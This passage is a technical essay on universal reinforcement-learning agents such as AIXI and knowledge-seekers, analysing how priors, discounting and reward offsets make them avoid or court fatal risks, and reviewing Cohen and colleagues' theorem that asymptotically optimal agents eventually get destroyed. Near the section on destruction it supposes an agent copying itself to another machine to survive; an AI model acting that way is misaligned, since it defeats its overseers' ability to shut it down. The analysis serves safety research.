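The same reasoning applies to irreversible acts that leave the agent alive. Suppose the agent would learn R bits by studying a coral reef and 2 bits by blowing the reef up to examine the rock underneath. Blowing it up first is worth 2 bits, because the information in the reef is then lost. Studying it first and then blowing it up is worth R + 2 bits, so an agent with enough time does that.

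If the agent has never studied the reef and R is 500, destroying it now would lose 500 bits of information. The loss would be zero if the agent fully understood the reef. A universal agent never understands anything quite completely, but the loss only has to be smaller than the information gained from the explosion. If further study would bring only 0.01 bits, an explosion worth 2 bits is the better experiment.

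The agent therefore has a reason to preserve something only while it has more to learn from it. It might leave a rainforest intact for a very long time because there is so much in it to study, but preserve a simple machine for only an afternoon. If two reefs are alike in every respect that the agent could learn about, it can blow up one without losing any information, as long as it can still study the other. It also never needs to return to a reef to refresh its memory, since by definition it keeps its whole history.

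Heavy discounting can reverse the order here too. If studying the reef takes a thousand steps and the explosion takes one, the agent may blow up the reef before learning much from it.

The things an agent preserves depend on its utility function. Shannon-KSA values every toss of a fair coin, so it has a reason to keep the coin intact no matter how well it understands it. KL-KSA would instead melt the coin down to find out what it is made of.

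## Is a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser more cautious?

Put a Bayes-optimal reward-maximiser in the corridor instead of KL-KSA. It earns 0.5 per step there. If the door is safe, the room behind it pays 1 per step forever. If the door is fatal, the agent gets 0 per step forever. (These figures, like those for KL-KSA, are illustrations.) With p as the probability that the door is fatal, its two options have these values:

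Stay: 0.5

Enter: 1 − p

The agent enters only if p is below 0.5. With the original door, p is 0.9 and entering is worth 0.1, so the agent stays where it is. The discount factor makes no difference, because each option gives reward at a constant rate.

Dying would also deprive the reward-maximiser of 0.5 reward on every remaining step, so the normalised value it stands to lose is 0.5 at both step ten and step ten million. Learning can even give it more to lose, whereas KL-KSA has less to lose as it learns. If the reward-maximiser receives c per step in the corridor, it enters when p is below 1 − c. It therefore accepts any risk below 80 per cent while it receives only 0.2 per step, but only risks below 20 per cent once it has learned how to get 0.8.

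Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker is at one extreme. Its delusion box gives it a reward of 1 at every step, and no door can lead to more, so it acts like an agent that only wants to survive. At the other extreme, an agent that gets a reward of 0.01 per step would accept a 98 per cent chance of death for a 2 per cent chance of a good room.

The two agents also treat the window in the door differently. Suppose looking through it takes one step without reward and reveals for certain whether the room is fatal. With p = 0.9, an agent that looks before choosing can expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 per step afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the plan is worth 0.545, so the reward-maximiser looks. It strongly prefers looking first to walking straight in, whereas KL-KSA is indifferent between them once it has nothing else to learn.

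With a discount factor of 0.9, however, looking is worth 0.495, just under the 0.5 the agent gets by carrying on, so it doesn't look. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never looks, even though looking is harmless and the room might permanently double its reward.

### The good enough effect

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, but Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the proof's key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

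Leike's version of the proof uses a world with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The other sends the agent through a chain of zero-reward states before returning it to the start. The chain is longer the later the agent enters it. An agent that enters at step t stays until only 1/t of its discount weight is left, which takes 66 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and t = 1,000. It can therefore expect a total reward of at most 1/t.

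There is some step after which the agent never goes on such an expedition again. Suppose instead that it kept setting off forever. A Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy, so late in its life it would know, each time it set off, that its plan was worth almost nothing. But the true world is deterministic, so observations never contradict it, and the agent's weight on it never falls below the prior weight w(μ). In that world the agent can earn 1/2 per step by staying put, so its best plan is always worth at least w(μ)/2. An agent that maximises value cannot keep choosing a plan it values at less than that. If w(μ) is 0.01, for example, the best plan is worth at least 0.005, while an expedition at step 1,000 brings at most 0.001.

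The class of computable environments also contains a world that is identical up to that step, after which the neglected action leads to a reward of 1. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two worlds, so it keeps collecting 1/2. It then falls short by 1/2 at every step and fails both the strong and the weak standard. Orseau called this the "good enough" effect.

The first world has no traps, since every expedition ends back at the start. The agent stops exploring because exploring reduces its reward, and it would stop even in a perfectly safe world.

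Giving up on exploration can also be right. In another of Leike's examples, with numbers filled in, there are 101 slot machines. The first pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent plays the first machine forever and loses 0.01 per step. Thompson sampling, which repeatedly picks a world at random according to the agent's current beliefs and acts as if that world were the true one, would try about 50 machines before finding the best. Over 100 steps it would lose about 50 units of reward, while the Bayes-optimal agent would lose 1.

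### A button that may never work

Cohen and colleagues work through a case in which one can see exactly when exploring stops being worthwhile. Each step, the agent presses one of two buttons. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else it never works at all. The prior gives "never" a weight of 1/2 and each starting step i a weight of

w(i) = 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2))

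That is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2 and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the agent tests the second button once, at step 0, and goes back to the first if the test fails. There is a 1/4 chance that the button works and pays 1 forever. Otherwise the agent loses one step's pay, which leaves it with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The test is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

Never testing is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore at first.

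Now suppose it tests the button at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a total prior weight of only 1/204, so the probability that the button never works rises to 102/103. Even if the agent could count on the button working now in every remaining case, another test would be worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is below 0.5, so the agent never presses the button again. If the button starts working at step 5,000, the agent will go on earning half of what it could.

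The stopping point depends on the discount factor and the initial weight on "never", neither of which has anything to do with safety. By the same reasoning, a failure at step 8 is already late enough to end all testing. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, that step becomes 98. If the discount factor stays at 0.9 but "never" starts with a weight of 1 per cent instead of 50, the bound does not rule out further tests until the agent has seen a failure at step 988.

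In this example, the agent loses only one step's reward if a test fails. Suppose instead that a failed test kills it. The probability that the button works is 1/4 at step 0, 1/3 at step 1 and 0.45 at step 8, and it keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it. Pressing the button is therefore always worth less than the 0.5 from the first button, so the agent never tries it.

This apparent prudence depends on the weight the prior gives to "never". If that weight is 40 per cent instead of 50, and the other weights rise in proportion, the probability that the button works climbs towards 0.6. The agent then waits while this probability is rising quickly and presses the button at step 9, accepting a 45 per cent chance of death. It has the same rewards, discount factor and rule for choosing actions as the agent that never pressed the button.

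Cohen and colleagues write that AIXI may decide, depending on its prior and what it has seen, that further exploration is "not worth the risk". They find this reasonable, given their theorem about what happens to agents that never stop exploring. But AIXI has no separate rule about death, which it treats as a run of zero rewards and weighs against its other options.

### Seven bits of dogma

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how much difference the prior can make in the worst case. A universal prior's weights depend on the programming language. This choice is harmless for pure prediction, where changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for AIXI. This is because an agent with a mistaken belief may avoid the action that would correct it, whereas a predictor sees the next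 symbol whatever it guessed.

Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, such as "stand still", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Then define a new environment ν that gives exactly the percepts ξ would give for as long as the agent follows π. At the first deviation, ν sends the agent to hell, with reward 0 forever. The dogmatic mixture combines the two:

ξ′ = (1/2) ν + (ε/2) ξ

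Here ε is a small number, say 0.01. The hell threat ν then has about 99 per cent of the weight. As long as the agent obeys, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation ever shifts weight from one to the other. Disobeying brings nothing if ν is true and at most 1 per step otherwise, so it is worth at most

ε/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.0099

The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 per step from obeying, so it disobeys only when it has almost nothing to lose. It will stand still forever for 0.02 per step, even if it could get 1 per step by taking one step to the left.

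This agent just keeps following the policy π. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does too, although it could get half of them right by tossing a coin.

The prior does not need to be extreme, as measured by program length. With ε = 0.01, switching to the rigged language makes no program more than seven bits longer. The rigged language itself is more complicated, because its definition has to include π.

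The same construction can make the agent reckless. If π is "open every door you come to", the agent would open even fatal doors because it expects hell if it walks past one. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is arbitrarily close to that policy's value in every environment, including those where the doors are fatal.

It could also open them because it expects a high reward. A prior can give 99.9 per cent of its weight to a world in which one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell. AIXI then takes the action it believes leads to heaven, and in a world where the two are swapped it goes to hell. For any AIXI, there is a world in which its first action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven.

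For the original door, a much smaller change is enough. At p = 0.9, the odds that the door is fatal are 9:1. If a different language lengthens the programs for the fatal worlds by four bits relative to those for the safe ones, the odds fall by a factor of 16, to 9:16. The door then has a 36 per cent chance of being fatal, and the agent goes in. Four bits is a tiny difference between two programming languages, but if the corridor looks the same in all the candidate worlds, nothing the agent sees there will correct for it.

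### Optimal under some prior

Calling a policy Bayes-optimal means little without naming the prior, since one prior can justify standing still and another opening every door. Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, for as long as the agent lives and follows it. For an agent with an endless discounted life, they show an approximate version for computable policies, in which some universal prior brings the optimal agent's value within any chosen margin of the policy's own.

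They also construct a single prior under which every policy is optimal, again for a finite lifetime. Suppose the agent has two buttons and lives for m steps. In a specially designed language, each program begins with m switches, one for each step, which either leave the buttons alone or swap their effects. All the settings take up the same number of bits, so they have equal weight, and each button is equally likely to have either button's effect. The agent therefore expects to see the same things whichever button it presses. If it faced a door, whether it went in would depend only on how it breaks ties.

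Leike and Hutter also apply these results to Legg–Hutter intelligence, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score under its own prior, but AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score almost as low as possible under a different one. A policy of doing nothing gets nearly the maximum score under a prior that favours it. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of language used to define the prior.

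Leike and Hutter themselves call the languages behind these priors unnatural, so one could reply that nobody would choose such priors. The language with the switches has no program shorter than the agent's whole life, and one would have to redesign it for an agent that lived longer. But it is hard to define which languages are natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank languages by how easily they simulate each other, which failed because the ranking it needed does not exist. Requiring that a language be easy to translate into some reference language doesn't solve the problem, because one would still have to choose the reference language.

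The bias wears off in some environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can recover from any mistake, a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon keeps growing. Leike explains that fully exploring such an environment takes a fixed number of steps, which become a smaller share of the horizon as it grows. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from exploring. The result also doesn't cover environments with fatal states, because an agent that enters one cannot get back to use what it has learned.

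### Moving the zero

The choice of rewards can change an agent's attitude to death even if the prior stays the same. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, because every policy receives that amount at every step. But if the interaction can end, a policy that ends it sooner receives the amount fewer times, which counts against the policy if the amount is positive and in its favour if it is negative.

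Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death, but the proof works only if rewards are never negative, as in the usual range from 0 to 1. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, the same agent seeks death. More exactly, they prove that if every reward is negative and some action leads to certain death, the agent takes such an action. No reward arrives after percepts stop, so death implicitly has a value of 0, which is the worst possible value in the first range and the best in the second.

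The door shows what happens between these two cases. Suppose that percepts stop if the door is fatal, and the designer shifts all the rewards by the same amount:

| Range of rewards | Pay in the corridor | Pay in the safe room | Risk of death the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 9.5 | 10 | Below 5% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Below 25% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Below 50% |
| −0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Below 67% |
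| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Anything short of certainty |
| −1 to 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Any, including certain death |

In every row, the safe room gives 0.5 more reward per step than the corridor. The rows differ only in how far the rewards are from zero, yet this difference takes the agent from refusing a 5 per cent risk of death to accepting certain death.

The effect disappears if death is an explicit state whose reward shifts with the other rewards. In the last row, a fatal room would then give a reward of −1 per step forever, entering would be worth −p, and the agent would again accept risks below 50 per cent. A designer who notices the problem can therefore fix the agent's attitude to death by representing death in the model and giving it a value.

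Martin and colleagues suggest using the effect on purpose. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, which might stop it before it became dangerous to people. They admit that such an agent would bring its own risks, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a hard design problem.

All this depends on interpreting missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a pessimistic agent that interprets it as ignorance and assumes the worst possible rewards in the missing cases. If rewards range from −1 to 0, this agent would assume a reward of −1 forever in those cases, so it would no longer seek death.

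Pessimism of this kind can also make an agent bolder. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 2 with an even chance that the interaction ends first. The safe action is better if the loss is read as death. But 1 and 2 are the only rewards in that world, so a pessimist who reads the loss as ignorance assumes it will get at least 1 per step afterwards. By their definition, the risky action is then worth 4/3, and the pessimist takes it every time.

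A designer can shift the zero point of Square-KSA's utility, so adding 1 to that utility removes the agent's preference for certain death. KL-KSA has no zero point that can be shifted in this way.

### The two agents compared

Neither agent is the more cautious at every door. If both stand in the corridor, the reward-maximiser earns 0.5 per step there, and KL-KSA has enough time to learn everything and doesn't discount, they behave as follows:

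| Chance that the door is fatal | Reward-maximiser | KL-KSA, 10 bits left in the corridor | KL-KSA, nothing else left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Enters at once | Studies the corridor first | Enters |
| 40% | Enters at once | Studies the corridor first | Enters |
| 90% | Never enters | Studies the corridor first | Enters |
| 100% | Never enters | Never enters before it has learned the rest | Is indifferent |

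When the door has a 40 per cent chance of being fatal, the reward-maximiser enters sooner than KL-KSA. It expects a reward of 0.6 per step from entering, and waiting only delays this higher reward. KL-KSA would lose 4 bits on average by entering before it had finished with the corridor. Someone who watched the two agents only briefly might well conclude that curiosity makes an agent careful. The reward-maximiser survives longer only when the door is probably fatal, and then only because the corridor's reward is high enough.

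The prior also affects the two agents differently. Suppose both have the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, and the first percept after disobeying would show whether the threat of hell was real. The reward-maximiser values disobeying at no more than 0.0099, so it never disobeys while it expects to earn more than 0.01 by obeying. For KL-KSA, learning whether the threat is real is worth only about 0.08 bits, but that value stays the same while the information available through obedience runs out, so the agent eventually disobeys. The four-bit change of language that made the reward-maximiser go through the door also raises the door's value to KL-KSA, from 0.77 bits to 2.86 if the room again holds 3 bits, but KL-KSA would have opened the door last in either case.

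A prior can therefore stop a reward-maximiser from ever investigating a question, but for KL-KSA it mostly affects when the agent investigates. With a finite-entropy prior and geometric discounting, KL-KSA cannot leave a question unanswered forever if it has a way to answer it, however dangerous. With the universal prior and a fast-growing horizon, it may. A reward-maximiser can leave any question unanswered if the answer is unlikely to increase its reward, even if it could find the answer safely by looking through a window.

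Several authors have therefore proposed combining reward maximisation with knowledge-seeking. Leike and Hutter write that adding an exploration component similar to a knowledge-seeking agent can reduce AIXI's dependence on its prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for the same purpose. The simplest combination would be to seek knowledge until some step and maximise reward from then on. Leike finds that this would work if the agent switched late enough, but the agent cannot check whether it has done so without knowing the true environment.

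Agents that keep returning to exploration don't need a single switch. Lattimore's reward-maximiser BayesExp, for example, explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. It is weakly asymptotically optimal under suitable discounting, whatever its prior. But Leike and Hutter warn that it achieves this by taking exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

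## Does learning every environment lead to destruction?

BayesExp takes such risks because Lattimore designed it to approach the best attainable reward in every computable environment, which AIXI does not do. AIXI falls short when a path it has given up on later starts to yield reward, so an agent that meets this standard has to keep checking such paths throughout its life. Leike adds that the agent must repeatedly explore for an entire effective horizon, because the reward may lie at the end of a long path.

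### Three agents that never stop exploring

BayesExp follows KL-KSA's plan for one effective horizon when the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds its threshold. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The periods of exploration get longer as the threshold falls, but they also become rarer, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn.

Suppose the agent starts with 20 bits of uncertainty and the threshold has fallen to 0.01 bits. Every burst so far was expected to yield at least 0.01 bits, so the expected number of bursts is at most 2,000. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an effective horizon of 459 steps, 2,000 bursts take up 918,000 steps, which is less than 1 per cent of a life of 100 million steps. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if this share goes to zero.

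If the discount weights are 1/k², the share of time spent exploring cannot go to zero, because the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age and a single burst of exploration takes up a fixed fraction of its life so far. Lattimore proved that no deterministic agent can be even weakly optimal in that case.

Inq explores at random. At each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/(m²(m + 1)), or less if it expects the expedition to yield little information. For a three-step expedition the limit is 1/36 per step, so random exploration takes Inq through all three steps at most about once in 47,000 tries. If the probability of exploring stayed above some fixed level, Inq would eventually gain more information than is available. The probability therefore goes to zero, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* proves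 that Inq is strongly optimal as long as its horizon stays bounded.

Inq has to explore at random, because no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal. When a deterministic agent explores, it does so with probability one, so its shortfall jumps each time. By randomizing, Inq can explore infinitely often while its probability of exploring at any given step tends to zero.

Cohen and colleagues reject simple random exploration with a shrinking rate because an agent can miss every moment when an action would work. Suppose an agent tries a lever with probability 1/t at step t, but the lever works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent then has a 29 per cent chance of never trying the lever when it works.

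Thompson sampling explores without calculating information gain. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the agent draws a world, acts on it for one effective horizon, and then draws another. The agent explores only when the drawn world offers a high reward somewhere unfamiliar. The paper proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero and shows that the agent is not strongly optimal. It leaves open whether the agent is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues later describe it that way.

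All three agents will go through the door that AIXI avoids. Suppose again that the door has a 90 per cent chance of being fatal, the corridor gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a safe room gives 1. The Thompson sampling agent draws a world with a safe room one time in ten and then enters, so the chance that it is still in the corridor after 20 draws is 12 per cent. It would never enter if the safe room gave 0.4, because staying in the corridor would give more.

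BayesExp and Inq would explore the room regardless of the reward inside. Once there is nothing left to learn in the corridor, BayesExp opens the door when its threshold falls below the 0.469 bits of information it expects to gain by doing so. If opening the door is the most informative single step available, Inq does so with a probability of up to one half at every step.

### The eighth pull

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about the true environment, this problem affects every agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. With probability 1, any given event, including the agent's destruction, will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

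The assumption, which they call "No Heaven", is that the agent's value does not approach 1, the highest value possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if it received 1 at every second step and 0 at the others, its value would be about 0.5. But it cannot receive near-perfect reward for nearly all of its horizon. An agent that did could stop exploring without breaking its guarantee, because no other world could offer anything better.

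The main step of the proof is a lemma that the agent must "try everything". Suppose the agent keeps returning to a lever but pulls it only seven times. A second world could behave exactly like the true one until the eighth pull, after which every reward is 1. This world is computable, since a program only has to simulate the true world and count the pulls.

The agent never makes an eighth pull, so it sees the same things, with the same probabilities, in both worlds. By the No Heaven assumption, its value in the true world eventually stays some margin below 1, say below 0.9, and so does its value in the second world. But whenever the agent stands at the lever in the second world, pulling it would give the agent a value of 1. Its value is therefore at least 0.1 below the optimum infinitely often, which is impossible for a strongly optimal agent in any computable world.

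Stopping after exactly seven pulls therefore has probability zero, as does stopping after any other number. These probabilities sum to zero, so with probability 1 the agent pulls the lever infinitely often.

The lemma also covers plans with several steps. Suppose the agent begins a three-step plan infinitely often but completes it only seven times. If it takes the first two steps infinitely often, it is repeatedly one action away from an eighth completion. A world in which that action leads to heaven gives the same contradiction. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from one step to two and then to three, and show that the agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often, provided that the plan's starting situation keeps recurring and a program can recognise that situation.

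This proof doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, because the agent's guarantee has to hold in the second world even if the agent considers that world extremely unlikely.

### From a small chance to certainty

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan would cause the event with a probability of at least ε. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. The chance that the event has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most

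(1 − ε)ⁿ

The agent's chance of survival goes to zero as it makes more attempts, however small the chance ε that each one destroys it. If ε is one in a thousand, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand attempts and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five thousand. If ε is one in a million, its chance of survival falls to 1 per cent after about 4.6 million attempts. The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent takes to make these attempts.

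The argument holds only if the risk of each attempt stays above some fixed positive level. If the first attempt has a 1/4 chance of killing the agent, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 1/2 chance of surviving them all. Destruction is then inaccessible under Cohen and colleagues' definition, although every attempt is still dangerous.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the agent always has some chance of finding buried treasure, it will eventually find the treasure unless it first loses access to it, most obviously by dying.

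### Looser standards

A weakly optimal agent can fall far short of optimal performance as long as it does so rarely. Cohen and colleagues' second theorem therefore covers only opportunities that recur regularly, meaning at a positive fraction of all steps in the long run. This includes a lever within reach at every hundredth step, but not one within reach only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which a weakly optimal agent could ignore forever. Under the theorem, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, so the agent might survive if its chances to destroy itself became rare enough.

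The proof of this second theorem has a gap when the dangerous plan is long. It shows that the agent cannot regularly be one action short of completing the plan, but then concludes that this happens only finitely often, which is a stronger claim.

The difference between strong and weak optimality matters when, for example, a cliff lies 20 unrewarded steps from a place where the agent earns 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a heaven at the cliff would be worth only 0.12 from where the agent starts, so it loses nothing by staying put. A strongly optimal agent must still reach the cliff eventually. In some possible world heaven begins right after the first step, so the agent has to take that step infinitely often, and the same then applies to each later step. A weakly optimal agent might set out so rarely that it could turn back every time without affecting its average. This would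 probably not save BayesExp, because its bursts of exploration keep getting longer.

Allowing the agent a small permanent shortfall does not help much either. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI, an agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling its environment. They prove that its shortfall eventually stays within any margin its designer chooses, provided that its class of predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour. If the margin is 0.1, an agent that earns 0.5 still cannot ignore the world in which the eighth pull leads to heaven, because it would fall short by 0.5 there. Only an agent that already earns more than 0.9 could ignore that possibility.

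AIQI would be destroyed more directly, because it takes random actions at a constant rate. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, Kim and Lee's proof allows one random choice in every 10,000 steps. With five actions available, AIQI takes each one at least once every 50,000 steps on average. If one of the five always leads over a cliff, AIQI will eventually take that action, however much it has learned about cliffs. Kim and Lee suggest knowledge-seeking as a more sophisticated way for AIQI to explore.

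### Destroyed or incapacitated?

An agent can also satisfy the theorem by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being "incapacitated". They admit that the word would be odd for a chess program, which never had this ability. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could not lose it without losing much else. They point out that a person can use a pen to self-destruct, as mental hospitals know.

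This is reasonable for a world as full of hazards as ours, but the definition also covers much happier cases. If a world's only danger is a cliff, an agent that builds an unbreakable fence along it counts as "incapacitated", even if it can still do everything else. The theorem does not distinguish this agent from one that has lost all its limbs. So how bleak the result is depends on how many independent ways of dying the world contains and how hard it is to remove them all.

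Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because any simple definition is open to objections. An agent might copy itself to another machine before the original stops receiving rewards, and on some theories of personal identity it would not have been destroyed. They suggest that sceptics who want a formal definition treat a particular person's brain as a probability distribution over answers, and define destruction as the set of histories for which that person would say, with more than 90 per cent probability, that the agent seems to have been destroyed. The proof works for this set as well as for any other.

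More seriously, the theorem does not strictly apply to any machine we could build, because *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in every computable world. But random exploration at a constant rate is easy to compute, and it leads an agent over the cliff whether or not the agent is optimal.

Cohen and colleagues also state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails. For Thompson sampling, the reason is roughly that, until the eighth pull, the world in which that pull leads to heaven predicts everything as well as the true world does, so it loses no weight relative to the true one. The agent will keep drawing that world and acting on it until it has made the pull.

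### Optimal at the bottom of the cliff

An agent that enters a fatal state can still be asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from that state. Inq's inventors note that even an agent that kills itself on the first step meets this standard. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

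The same is true of guarantees about knowledge. A dead knowledge-seeker receives the same percept forever. Even an expert who knew the true environment could learn nothing more from that percept, so the dead agent soon does as well as the expert would in its place.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps if their environment has them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because it shows that asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement, is enough to doom the agent.

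### A knowledge-seeker without rewards

The theorem does not directly cover KL-KSA, which has no rewards and therefore no heaven. Extending it would require showing that KL-KSA also tries everything. The learning guarantee that Orseau and colleagues proved seems to be enough to show this, but the argument below is a sketch, not a published theorem.

Suppose KL-KSA keeps returning to the lever but never pulls it an eighth time. In the true world, the lever does nothing. A second possible world is identical until the eighth pull, after which a red light shines forever. Everything the agent sees is equally likely in both worlds, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the second world's program is 20 bits longer, that world keeps about a millionth of the true world's weight.

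The agent's prediction for the eighth pull therefore never converges to the truth. This contradicts the guarantee, which also covers actions the agent does not take, so the agent must pull the lever again. The same argument applies to every later pull. If each pull carries a fixed risk of death, the cumulative risk approaches certainty, as it does for a reward-maximiser.

If the true world has nearly all the weight, an eighth pull is worth only about 0.00002 bits. But that value stays the same as the agent runs out of other things to learn. The argument needs no version of the No Heaven assumption because, with a finite-entropy prior, no place can supply KL-KSA with information at a steady rate forever. A reward-maximiser, by contrast, might find a place that gives a reward of 1 forever and stay there.

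The sketch fails if KL-KSA can delay investigating a question forever, as it may be able to with the universal prior and a fast-growing horizon. It also fails for Shannon-KSA, which might keep watching a source of static and never touch the lever again.

### Why not settle for Bayes-optimality?

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, as in the two-button example. A reader commenting on Cohen's forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked why the paper calls for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents instead of recommending Bayes-optimal ones.

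Cohen replied that the simplest form of parenting would involve parents helping a Bayes-optimal agent. How much such an agent explores depends on its prior, and almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so one can say little about its exploration in general. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no guarantee that it would find the right balance. Parents might be able to steer it towards situations where the two conflict less.

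Leike and Hutter's results on dogmatic priors support this reply. Depending on its prior, a Bayes-optimal agent may refuse to explore even when exploring is harmless, or it may take fatal actions whenever they are available. Giving up asymptotic optimality therefore means that destruction is no longer certain, but it does not ensure safety.

Another reader objected that the theorem concerns agents that must do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that people know the laws won't change, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen answered that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

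The objection is right about repeated trials. The agent has to make an eighth pull only because its guarantee covers worlds in which the eighth pull differs from the first seven. If it had to do well only in worlds where the lever always does the same thing, a few pulls might be enough, and it would very probably survive them if each carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of destruction.

But Cohen is right about dangers that kill at the first attempt. Suppose the agent has to do well in just two worlds, one where the lever is fatal and one where it leads to heaven. An agent that never pulled the lever would fall short forever in the second world, so it has to pull the lever in both. Narrowing the class of worlds therefore protects the agent from small risks it would otherwise take repeatedly, but not from a single fatal experiment.

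Another option is to exclude environments with traps. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) states that an agent converges quickly to the best policy if it can leave every state and reach the states where that policy settles. The paper's example of a robot that cannot recover from being destroyed does not meet this condition.

A third reader wondered what guarantee could be weaker than asymptotic optimality and still be useful. One commenter suggested comparing an agent with the best algorithm in a class too simple to contain the perfect answer, but could not find a suitable class. Even the class of fast algorithms includes one that happens to pick the best action by luck. Cohen did not think there was a really good answer, and could offer only the paper's guarantee for Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

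## Do curious learning systems run into danger in experiments?

Nobody can run KL-KSA or AIXI as written, so experiments on curiosity use neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network receives a curiosity bonus for meeting something new, either on top of an ordinary reward or in place of it, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more. Such an agent comes nowhere near considering every computable world, and it often plays a video game, where it gets another try after dying. Two studies from 2018, which share three authors, seem at first to disagree about what it does there, since curious players learned to stay alive in one study while a curious player in the other kept returning to objects that could kill it.

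### Dying is dull

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, without rewarding them for their scores. A second network predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error. In principle this reward is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to what happened, which makes the agent roughly similar to Shannon-KSA.

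The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of a game. With that signal, an agent can play some games well without curiosity. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent can reach a high score with only a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. Without the signal, dying is an ordinary step that takes the agent back to the start of the game. The agent has seen the start many times and can predict it well, so it gets little reward there.

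According to Burda and colleagues, the agents avoided dying because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, but losing the last life brings back the familiar uniform wall.

The curious agents scored more points than randomly acting ones in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the prediction network represented the screen. Scores are only indirect evidence about survival, because they don't measure deaths. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

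When curiosity drove both players in two-player Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game. The background colours began to change at random, and the game stopped responding to the players' actions. This is a fatal state in the sense used here, and a noisy one, until someone restarts the program. The players probably reached it just by continuing to play, since their rallies had been getting longer before the colours began to change.

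### Danger is new

The second study, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), uses a different bonus. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The second network makes larger errors on screens unlike those it has trained on, so its error measures novelty.

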